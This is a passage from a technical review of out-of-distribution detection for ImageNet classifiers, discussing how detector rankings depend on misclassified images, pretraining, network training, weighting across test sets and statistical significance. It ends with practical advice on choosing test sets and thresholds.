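A higher AUROC can come from lower scores for OOD images or from higher scores for ID images. Yang and colleagues separated the ID photographs that the network classifies correctly from those it gets wrong. If $a$ is the network's accuracy, the overall AUROC is a weighted average of two parts:

$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1-a)\cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}$$

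The first part compares OOD images with correctly classified ID photographs, and the second compares OOD images with misclassified ID photographs. The table gives both comparisons for ImageNet-OOD, along with how well each score separates correctly classified ID photographs from misclassified ones.

| Comparison | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified ID above OOD | 86.9% | 86.3% | 85.4% |
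| Misclassified ID above OOD | 54.7% | 61.8% | 62.4% |
| Correctly classified ID above misclassified ID | 86.4% | 77.7% | 76.2% |

For a network with 76% accuracy, about that of a standard ResNet-50, the maximum logit loses 0.5 points to MSP on correctly classified photographs and gains 1.7 on misclassified ones, for a net lead of 1.2 points. When Yang and colleagues ranked all the images by each score, the OOD images had nearly the same ranks under both, so the maximum logit is no better at ranking them low. Its lead comes from ranking misclassified photographs higher than MSP does.

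Which detector is better depends on what it is meant to flag. A detector of unfamiliar objects should accept a misclassified photograph of a beagle, because beagles are an ImageNet class, but a detector of the classifier's mistakes should flag it. When Yang and colleagues counted misclassified photographs among the images to flag, MSP had the highest AUROC in every comparison. On OpenImage-O, ASH-B went from leading MSP by 5.5 points to trailing it by 1.7, and on ImageNet-OOD the maximum logit fell 2.8 points behind MSP.

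The same split can reverse the order of two detectors that differ more. Across 56 ResNet-50s, Krumpl and colleagues found that MSP was slightly better than the nearest-neighbour detector at separating correctly classified photographs from OOD images, with an AUROC of 90.7% against 89.1%. On misclassified photographs, MSP was far worse, at 67.7% against 84.0%. At 76% accuracy, the formula gives MSP an overall AUROC of about 85%, compared with the 87.9% they report for nearest neighbours. If the four numbers stayed the same while accuracy rose, MSP would overtake nearest neighbours at about 91% accuracy.

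Detector rankings probably also depend on how the classifier was trained. In networks trained with MixUp, which blends pairs of photographs, or CutMix, which pastes a piece of one photograph into another, all 21 detectors did about equally well against correctly classified and misclassified photographs.

The ID photographs are the same for both OOD sets, so the misclassified ones cannot by themselves explain why two detectors swap ranks. Misclassified photographs matter most when many OOD images have similar scores to theirs. If nearly all the OOD images score lower, every detector separates them from the ID photographs, and a detector gains little by giving the misclassified photographs higher scores.

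### What the backbone learned before fine-tuning

Pretraining on ImageNet-21K improves both logit and feature scores, but it usually helps feature scores more. Bitterwolf and colleagues plotted each network's average FPR on NINCO against its accuracy. With MSP, FPR fell roughly linearly as accuracy rose, so pretrained networks did better partly because they classify better. With each network's best detector, there was no such trend. Networks trained only on ImageNet-1K all had about the same FPR, whatever their accuracy, and most of those pretrained on ImageNet-21K had a much lower one. BiT-m, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, has an accuracy of only 82% and an unremarkable FPR with MSP, but with ViM it beats every network trained only on ImageNet-1K.

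A plausible reason is that a network pretrained on 21,000 classes has to learn many more distinctions than one trained on only 1,000. Its features may still distinguish a fur seal from a sea lion after fine-tuning has replaced the final layer. The logits for the 1,000 classes need not preserve that difference, but a detector that uses the features can still detect it.

The kind of pretraining matters as much as the amount. The table compares ViT-B networks with 384-pixel inputs. Its averages are calculated from Bitterwolf and colleagues' rounded results for two groups of NINCO classes. ImageNet-12K is a 12,000-class subset of the larger ImageNet collection. DeiT3 is a training recipe for ViTs that Bitterwolf and colleagues describe as distillation-based, meaning the network learns partly from another network's outputs.

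| Training before or with ImageNet-1K | Accuracy | FPR, MSP | FPR, relative Mahalanobis | FPR, cosine similarity with softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 69.5% | 57.1% | 69.8% |
| ImageNet-21K | 86.0% | 51.9% | 31.1% | 45.0% |
| ImageNet-21K with DeiT3 | 86.7% | 61.8% | 48.8% | 47.7% |
| CLIP | 86.2% | 64.9% | 53.8% | 54.3% |
| CLIP, then ImageNet-12K | 87.0% | 48.9% | 48.4% | 39.1% |

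The network trained with CLIP and ImageNet-12K has the highest accuracy and the lowest FPR with MSP. Relative Mahalanobis hardly improves on MSP on this network, but it lowers the FPR by about 21 points on the ImageNet-21K network. It is also the best of the three detectors on the ImageNet-21K network, 14 points ahead of cosine similarity, whereas cosine similarity is best after CLIP and ImageNet-12K training, with a nine-point lead over relative Mahalanobis.

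More training data can even make a feature score worse. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested an EfficientNet-B7, a convolutional network, that was trained on labels another network gave to JFT-300M, a Google collection of about 300 million images. Its accuracy is higher than that of the version trained only on ImageNet-1K (86.8% against 84.9%), but so is its average FPR with Mahalanobis (87% against 68%). The JFT-300M version was the only network in the study whose best detector did not use the features directly.

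It is still unclear why CLIP and distillation produce less useful features for these detectors. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that CLIP separates fine-grained classes less well than DINOv2, a ViT that learns from images without labels. This would hurt detection on NINCO, where many classes are closely related to an ImageNet class. Adding ordinary classification training seems to help, since the network with ImageNet-12K training after CLIP has a lower FPR than the one with CLIP alone for all three detectors in the table.

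Fine-tuning may also remove some of what a network learned during pretraining. In the study of DINOv2, fine-tuning the network on ImageNet-1K made detection worse on three of four OOD sets. The augreg and augreg2 ViTs also suggest this, since they differ only in fine-tuning but get very different results with Mahalanobis. Comparisons of pretraining methods therefore depend partly on how researchers fine-tuned the networks.

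MSP gives mixed results too. Kuang and Wong (2026), in *Understanding vision transformer quantization robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection*, used it with small ViTs on five OOD sets, including iNaturalist and Textures. At full numerical precision, pretraining on the larger ImageNet raised the average AUPR by 7.6 points for a standard ViT, but the pretrained DeiT3 network scored 3.3 points lower than the one without pretraining. The two DeiT3 networks also differed in image augmentation, so pretraining may not explain the lower score.

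### Whether the network has already seen the OOD classes

If ImageNet-21K pretraining helps only because the network learned the OOD classes, the benefit should be much smaller for classes outside ImageNet-21K. Bitterwolf and colleagues split NINCO into 55 classes that belong to an ImageNet-21K class and 9 that do not. The table shows how many points lower the average FPR is for a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K than for the same type of network trained only on ImageNet-1K. A negative number means that pretraining raised the FPR.

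| Network | MSP, 9 outside classes | MSP, 55 overlapping classes | Mahalanobis, 9 outside classes | Mahalanobis, 55 overlapping classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, 384 pixels | 13.5 | 18.3 | 24.9 | 33.8 |
| SwinV2-B | 6.1 | 20.9 | 18.8 | −1.8 |
| DeiT3-B, 384 pixels | −2.5 | 6.8 | 16.3 | 9.1 |
| DeiT3-B, 224 pixels | 1.3 | 6.2 | 14.6 | 8.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 12.7 | 18.3 | 28.3 | 14.2 |
| BiT | 4.5 | 12.1 | 42.3 | 32.1 |
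| EfficientNetV2-M | 14.1 | 14.6 | 3.5 | −1.1 |

With Mahalanobis, pretraining helped six of the seven networks more on OOD classes outside ImageNet-21K than on those inside it, the opposite of what prior exposure to the OOD classes would produce. The ViT was the exception, but pretraining still lowered its FPR by 25 points on the outside classes. Prior exposure therefore cannot be the main reason that pretraining helps Mahalanobis.

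With MSP, by contrast, all seven networks gained more on the overlapping classes, although the difference is only half a point for EfficientNetV2-M. Having seen the classes may therefore help MSP somewhat. Bitterwolf and colleagues, who saw no substantial difference overall, warned that the groups differ in size and difficulty. One unusual class can shift an average over nine classes by several points.

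### Where the OOD images lie among the features

The best score depends on where the OOD images fall relative to the classes, even when the network is fixed and the style doesn't change. To show this, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) constructed two small datasets of points in a plane, each with two ID classes, in *No True State-of-the-Art?*. They compared two detectors, MSP on a linear classifier and the distance to the nearest training point. Both methods classify every ID test point correctly.

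In the first dataset, the OOD points are far from both the ID points and the boundary between the classes. A linear classifier becomes more confident with distance from the boundary, so MSP gives every OOD point a higher score than every ID point. Its AUROC is 0%, while the distance score's is 100%. The cyanobacterium in NINCO may be a real example, since Mahalanobis detects it on a ViT and MSP does not.

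In the second dataset, the OOD points lie near the boundary, where the classifier is unsure, so MSP has an AUROC of 100%. The ID points are widely spread, and a few of them are outliers close to the OOD points. An OOD point's nearest training point is often one of these outliers, while an ordinary ID point may be further from its neighbours. The distance score has an AUROC of 32.5%, so it usually ranks an OOD point as more familiar than an ID point.

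These examples prove that neither kind of score is better for every possible dataset, but they don't show how often each situation occurs with real images. Tajwar and colleagues provide evidence on that. They trained ResNet-34s on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and tested detectors on 16 pairs of ID and OOD collections. One detector, ODIN, softens the softmax probabilities and slightly alters the image before scoring it. The table gives the number of pairs on which the first detector had the higher AUROC when no OOD images were used for tuning.

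| Comparison | All training images | 10% of training images |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis beats MSP | 14 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis beats ODIN | 12 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| ODIN beats MSP | 14 of 16 | 13 of 16 |

No detector won on every pair, which is the inconsistency the paper's title refers to. With the full training sets, the order is still fairly stable, and Mahalanobis's 14 wins out of 16 would be a good reason to choose it over MSP. The amount of training data changed the order more than the OOD collection did. Tajwar and colleagues attribute Mahalanobis's decline with less data to its covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate from few images. For a ResNet-34 with 512 features, the matrix has about 131,000 distinct entries, while a tenth of CIFAR-10's training set is only 5,000 images.

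ImageNet-1K has about 1.3 million training photographs, so the covariance is much less of a problem for a ViT with 768 features. The result suggests that an ImageNet ranking may be a poor guide to choosing a detector for a network fine-tuned on a small collection. The 16 pairs also use tiny images and one older network, so the counts do not carry over to ImageNet.

### How much each cause contributes

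Krumpl and colleagues (January 2026) used an analysis of variance to measure how much of the variation in AUROC comes from the network, the detector, the OOD images and the interactions among them. They tested 56 ResNet-50s that differ only in how they were trained. They grouped eight test sets into four categories: near (SSB-hard and NINCO), far (iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O), extreme (handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing) and NINCO's synthetic images.

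The OOD category explains the largest share of the variance, 34.2%, but that share reflects differences in average difficulty between categories. If every detector lost 20 points between the far and near sets, the category would explain a lot of variance and the ranking would stay the same. Rankings change through interactions, where one detector loses more than another. An invented example with two detectors shows that even a small interaction can reverse their order.

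| | A, far | B, far | A, near | B, near | Share from category | Share from detector | Share from interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same order | 90% | 85% | 70% | 65% | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| Order reverses | 90% | 85% | 70% | 75% | 90% | 0% | 10% |

In the second row, the category accounts for 90% of the variance, yet the two detectors rank in opposite order on near and far sets. The real results divide as follows.

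| Source of variation | Share of variance | Effect on the order of detectors |
|---|---|---|
| OOD category | 34.2% | None |
| Network | 9.7% | None |
| Network and category together | 3.4% | None |
| Detector | 7.1% | An order that holds everywhere |
| Detector and network together | 21.1% | Changes between networks |
| Detector and category together | 5.3% | Changes between categories |
| All three together | 8.7% | Changes for particular networks and categories |
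| Remainder | 10.6% | Possible changes between sets in one category |

The four rows that involve the detector add up to 42.1%. Half of that is the interaction between detector and network, and about an eighth is the interaction between detector and category. So on these ResNet-50s, using a different training method changes the detector ranking much more than using a different category of OOD images does. Ordinary differences between test sets in the same category would produce most of the three-way interaction, even though it looks larger than the interaction between detector and category. Its F-value, which would be close to 1 if those differences were the only cause, is 1.16, compared with 39 for the interaction between detector and category.

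Averaging by category hides some reordering, because differences between sets in the same category, such as Mahalanobis's wide gap between Textures and iNaturalist, are counted in the remainder. The shares of variance also depend on which test sets Krumpl and colleagues included. The interaction between detector and category fell to 2.6% when they left out the digits and clothing, so those images probably cause much of it. Leaving out the near sets instead raised the interaction between detector and network to about a third of the variance, because the near sets are hard for every combination of detector and network, so results on them vary less.

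About a quarter of the 56 networks were trained adversarially, on images altered to cause mistakes. A researcher who compared only ordinary networks might find a smaller effect of training. But common training recipes can also reverse the order of two detectors. With the original ResNet-50, ReAct had an FPR95 of 16.8% and the maximum logit 30.6%. TorchVision's newer recipe, which combines MixUp, CutMix and other techniques, raised accuracy from 76.2% to 80.9%, but it also raised ReAct's FPR95 to 88.6% and the maximum logit's to 77.5%. The newer recipe largely removes the pattern of activations that ReAct relies on. Changes in training affected every detector. Even SCALE, which had the best average rank over the 56 networks, averaged only 5.15 out of 21.

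Krumpl and colleagues also checked ViT-B/16 networks from four sources, all trained only on ImageNet-1K. Higher accuracy again did not bring better detection. Relative Mahalanobis, nearest neighbours and GRAM, which compares statistics of features from several layers, still performed fairly well, while detectors that reshape the features got much worse. Guglielmo and Masana likewise found that ASH collapsed on a ViT. Krumpl and colleagues call their check preliminary and did not repeat the analysis of variance for ViTs, so the 21.1% and 5.3% apply only to ResNet-50. The relative sizes of the two interactions are unknown for ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which appear in many of the strongest combinations on NINCO.

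## How to combine and report results from several test sets

The ranking of detectors changes with the OOD images and the network, but a leaderboard requires one number per detector. Averaging over test sets gives that number, but the top-ranked detector then depends on the weight of each set.

### An average contains a choice of weights

On the ResNet-50 that Zhang and colleagues tested, MSP has an average AUROC of 76.02% on the near sets and 85.23% on the far sets. ViM has 72.08% and 92.68%. If the near sets get a weight of $w$ and the far sets get $1-w$, ViM's lead in the weighted average is

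$$(1-w)(92.68-85.23) - w\,(76.02-72.08) = 7.45 - 11.39\,w$$

ViM comes out ahead when $w$, the weight on the near sets, is below 7.45/11.39, or about 0.654.

Three ordinary ways of averaging the same five OpenOOD sets do not agree on the winner.

| What counts equally | Weight of the near sets | MSP | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The near group and the far group | 50% | 80.6% | 82.4% |
| Each of the five sets | 40% | 81.5% | 84.4% |
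| Each image | 64% | 77.5% | 75.8% |

MSP leads in the last row even though the near sets have slightly less than 65% of the weight. SSB-hard contains 49,000 of the 54,879 near images, and ViM does worst on it, so the weights within a group matter too.

A weighted average of the test sets' AUROCs equals the AUROC on a stream that draws its OOD images from those sets in proportion to the weights. The same is true of FPR95, because the threshold depends only on the ID images. Choosing weights therefore means predicting the mix of OOD images the classifier will receive. Pooling all the images assumes that 57% of them will resemble those in SSB-hard, simply because SSB-hard supplies that share of the test images. Without a prediction, one could compare the detectors on their worst set. For both detectors that is SSB-hard, where MSP leads by 6.55 points.

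### How large a difference has to be

The standard error of an FPR95, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, is largest when $p$ is 50%. From this, Rozumnyi and colleagues get a bound that holds for any detector:

$$\text{standard error} \le \frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}}$$

The standard error is at most 1.95 points for the 655 images of Fi-ImageNet-1k, so a 95% confidence interval extends less than 3.9 points either side of the estimate. The bound on the standard error is 4.0 points for the 153 checked images from Places and 0.2 points for SSB-hard.

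These intervals describe one detector at a time. In a comparison on the same images, the mistakes that two detectors share cancel out. Let $b$ be the number of OOD images that only the first detector accepts and $c$ the number that only the second accepts. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

and treats the difference as significant at the 5% level when $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

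On DINOv3-7B, relative Mahalanobis++ has an FPR95 of 64.4% on Fi-ImageNet-1k, and the runner-up, cosine similarity with softmax, has 67.2%, a gap of about 18 images. If the two detectors disagree on 40 images, $z$ is 2.8 and the lead is probably real. If they disagree on 200, $z$ is 1.3 and chance could easily explain it. The lead is significant if they disagree on at most about 84 images, whereas two detectors with unrelated errors would disagree on about 295. Readers can't work out the number of disagreements from the published rates, but they could count them from a file with every detector's score for every image.

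Comparing many detectors makes it more likely that one will appear better than another by chance. Twenty-one detectors form 210 pairs, and if all were equally good, about ten pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level. On a very large test set, even differences too small to matter can be statistically significant. Half a point on SSB-hard is 245 of its 49,000 images, which is a significant difference unless the two detectors disagree on more than about 15,600 images.

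The formula also treats images as independent draws, which is a poor assumption for conclusions about new classes. For NINCO's 5,879 images, it bounds the standard error at 0.65 points, but the images come from only 64 classes, and results differ widely between classes. If the FPR varied between classes with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average over 64 classes would have a standard error of 3.75 points. Comparing detectors class by class is therefore a better basis for generalising beyond NINCO's classes.

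### Retraining the same network

Sampling error accounts only for the choice of images. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, examined other factors that can change a detector's ranking. They trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds and compared seven detectors, using photographs of house numbers as OOD images.

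Accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.27 points across seeds, but the nearest-neighbour detector's FPR95 had a standard deviation of 19 points. A detector that compares how densely training images surround an image and its neighbours came first with one seed and last with another. When Szyc and colleagues kept one network and drew different OOD images, the nearest-neighbour result varied by only 0.45 points, and the order of the detectors stayed almost the same.

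Augmentation, the random alteration of training images, mattered as much. With cropping and padding, Energy was the best of the seven detectors, with an FPR95 of 37.8%. With MixUp it was the worst, at 96.3%, and Mahalanobis was the best, at 44.1%.

The ranking was steadier when the OOD images came from CIFAR-100. Energy and the maximum logit took the first two places with every seed, and MSP was always third. All these image results come from small convolutional networks and small images, so the size of the effect may be quite different for an ImageNet ViT. But Krumpl and colleagues found, using 56 ResNet-50s, that training also changes the ranking of detectors on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues averaged three training runs on their smaller benchmarks but not on ImageNet-1K, so their ImageNet results include no estimate of the variation between runs.

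A researcher who claims that one detector is better than another in general needs to retrain the network with other seeds, but a company that has already chosen a downloaded network can ignore them because its weights will not change.

### What to publish with the average

An average FPR of 30% on NINCO could mean that a detector accepts 30% of the images in every class, or that it accepts every image in 19 of the 64 classes and none in the rest. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend showing the distribution over classes. Their plot gives, for each value of FPR, the share of classes on which the detector does at least that well, and the area above the curve is the mean FPR. If one detector's curve is higher everywhere, it has the better distribution at every level of difficulty. If the curves cross, the choice depends on whether the user cares more about easy or hard classes.

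They also ask researchers to publish the results for each class, so that readers can look up the kinds of images they expect. An improvement on most classes is better evidence than the same improvement in the mean, which may come from a few classes that happen to suit the detector. Researchers should report the number of failed synthetic tests alongside these results.

Zhang and colleagues list near and far AUROC in separate columns and give the network and training method for each entry. The network and training method are easy to overlook. AugMix, which trains a network on blends of altered versions of each image, raised the near AUROC of MSP on ResNet-50 by 1.47 points and that of ASH by 3.99. ASH leads MSP by 2.15 points when both use the standard network, but comparing ASH on the AugMix network with MSP on the standard one would show a lead of 6.14.

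Comparisons therefore need to run every detector on the same network, then repeat this on several networks. Relative Mahalanobis has a near AUROC of 76.99% on ResNet-50, 78.34% on Swin-T (a transformer of about the same size) and 80.09% on ViT-B/16. A sensible minimum would be a convolutional network, a ViT trained only on ImageNet-1K and a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K, since detectors behave very differently on these three.

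### Tuning on the test images

Many detectors have adjustable settings, such as ReAct's cap on feature values or the number of neighbours in a nearest-neighbour search. Zhang and colleagues criticise researchers who choose these settings, or even train the network, with the same OOD images they use for the final test.

Part of the resulting advantage is luck. If ten settings were equally good and their errors were independent, the best of the ten would look about 1.5 standard errors better than it is, or nearly three points on 655 images. The errors of similar settings are correlated, so the effect is usually smaller.

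A setting can also suit one kind of OOD image, which can raise AUROC far more. Li and colleagues deliberately used the OOD images to choose the feature directions that best separated them from ImageNet, then computed the Mahalanobis distance in those directions alone. Across four networks, AUROC rose by more than ten points on average. But on a small ViT, the directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on Textures and iNaturalist. A researcher who tunes on the test set may unknowingly get some of this benefit, which won't carry over to users with other images.

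OpenOOD v1.5 reserves 5,000 ImageNet validation photographs and 1,763 OpenImage-O images for tuning, and picks the setting with the highest AUROC on them. Although these images are kept out of the test sets, they still expose detectors to the style of one far set but not to that of any near set. Tuning on one collection and testing only on others would avoid this.

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar styles

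In full-spectrum evaluation, Zhang and colleagues count restyled and corrupted pictures of the 1,000 classes as ID, so a detector must accept them. They use ImageNet-R, 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, and ImageNet-V2, a later collection of photographs of the same classes. The OOD images stay the same.

The table gives AUROC on ResNet-50 for the detectors MSP, SHE and GradNorm. SHE compares an image's features with a stored pattern for each class. GradNorm uses the size of the gradient that would push the probabilities towards equal values.

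| Detector | Near, standard | Near, full-spectrum | Far, standard | Far, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02% | 60.79% | 85.23% | 72.32% |
| SHE | 73.78% | 61.21% | 90.92% | 83.04% |
| GradNorm | 72.96% | 62.70% | 90.25% | 83.49% |

MSP loses 15 points on the near sets, and the order of the three detectors reverses on those sets. The full-spectrum margins are small, but the reversal shows that a ranking depends on the ID images as well as the OOD ones.

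The classifier's accuracy also falls, from 76.18% to 54.35%. A detector with a perfect score in this evaluation would accept every altered picture, and the classifier would then mislabel almost 46% of the ID images it received. Four examples show where detecting new classes differs from detecting the classifier's errors.

| Image and the label it gets | New class? | Classifier error? |
|---|---|---|
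| Photograph of a beagle, "beagle" | No | No |
| Drawing of a beagle, "beagle" | No | No |
| Drawing of a beagle, "teapot" | No | Yes |
| Photograph of a fur seal, "sea lion" | Yes | Yes |

MSP does worse in full-spectrum evaluation because it gives low scores to misclassified images. Users who want to discover unfamiliar objects should use the full-spectrum score, but those who mainly want correct labels should measure how many of the accepted images are labeled correctly.

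A third task would be to flag the drawing just because it is a drawing. Li and colleagues think a classifier's outputs are a bad basis for this, because engineers design and train classifiers to give the same answer when only the style changes.

### The case against using classifiers at all

Li and colleagues object to the detection methods themselves, as well as to the choice of test sets. They argue that a classifier learns only to tell its own classes apart, so whether its features also separate those classes from everything else is a matter of luck. A feature-based detector can measure only whether an image's features are unusual, and a logit-based detector only whether its label is uncertain, but neither shows that the image comes from outside the classes.

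They support this with several experiments. For each network, they trained a linear classifier, called an oracle, to separate ImageNet features from those of a particular OOD set, then tested it on held-out images. Even though the oracle had trained on features from the OOD set, its error on ImageNet-OOD was still more than 5% for the largest DINOv2, a network pretrained on internet-scale data. They attribute the remaining error to features that do not distinguish the two kinds of image, a problem no new detection score could fix.

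Uncertainty is an unreliable sign that an image is OOD, because ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes naturally get uncertain labels too. Logit-based detectors separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. Better estimates of uncertainty would not help, because a model becomes more certain of its parameters as ID training data grows, yet images of other classes still exist.

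If this is right, a detector ranks high on a test set when its score happens to suit the network's features on those OOD images, and averaging over more sets would only combine more of these chance matches.

One objection to this argument is that the oracle is a linear classifier, so its remaining error is not a strict limit for detectors such as Mahalanobis or nearest neighbours, which can have curved boundaries. The argument is also strongest for networks trained only on the ID classes, and many of the best current detectors use networks with much broader training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining on many classes generally helps. Rozumnyi and colleagues measured an AUROC of 96.2% on ImageNet-OOD with the best detector on EVA02-L, although this network had been trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of those images.

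A detector can be useful even if its score doesn't, in principle, measure the right thing. For example, Mahalanobis++ on EVA02-L flags 83% of NINCO's images at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID photographs, and that result holds for those images whatever the formula was meant to measure.

The reply works for the kinds of images that someone has tested, but it may not work for others. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the best AUROC with EVA02-L falls to 84.2%, and the detector with the lowest FPR95 still accepts 65% of the images. Vision-language models did far better on these photographs when given the correct OOD names, which suggests that their features contain much of the necessary information. Without the names, the models lacked information about what to look for, which fits the objection that the useful features depend on the OOD images.

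### Matching the tests to the expected images

Users who know roughly what inputs the classifier will receive can choose test sets that resemble those inputs and weight each set's result by the expected share of inputs of that kind.

| Expected images | Suitable test | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Close relatives of the known classes | NINCO and Fi-ImageNet-1k | Mostly wildlife in NINCO; only 655 images in Fi-ImageNet-1k |
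| Other objects in ordinary photographs | ImageNet-OOD | No organisms |
| Varied photographs from the web | OpenImage-O | Near and far images mixed together |
| Surfaces or scenes | The checked images from Textures and Places | Only 288 and 153 images |
| Pictures from a covered or broken camera | NINCO's synthetic tests | No realistic photographs |
| Known objects in new styles | ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C, as ID images | Low classifier accuracy |

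If the images to reject are very predictable, training the classifier with an extra "anything else" class may work better than a detector. The training examples for that class have to resemble the images it will need to catch. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines.

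The share of OOD images in the stream also matters, and neither AUROC nor FPR95 reflects it. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are OOD and a detector has an FPR95 of 40%. It catches 60 of the 100 but also flags 495 of the 9,900 ID images, so only about one flag in nine is correct. If 2,000 of the images were OOD, the same detector would catch 1,200 and wrongly flag 400, so three flags in four would be correct. A user with the first stream might accept a lower threshold to reduce false alarms.

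Public test sets are best for drawing up a shortlist of detectors. The final choice should rest on pictures from the user's own source, each checked by a person for objects from the known classes. With 400 OOD pictures, the standard error of the FPR is at most 2.5 points, which is small enough to distinguish detectors whose FPRs differ by ten points. The user also needs pictures of known objects from the same source to set the threshold, because a threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet's photographs may accept far fewer from a camera in a dim warehouse.
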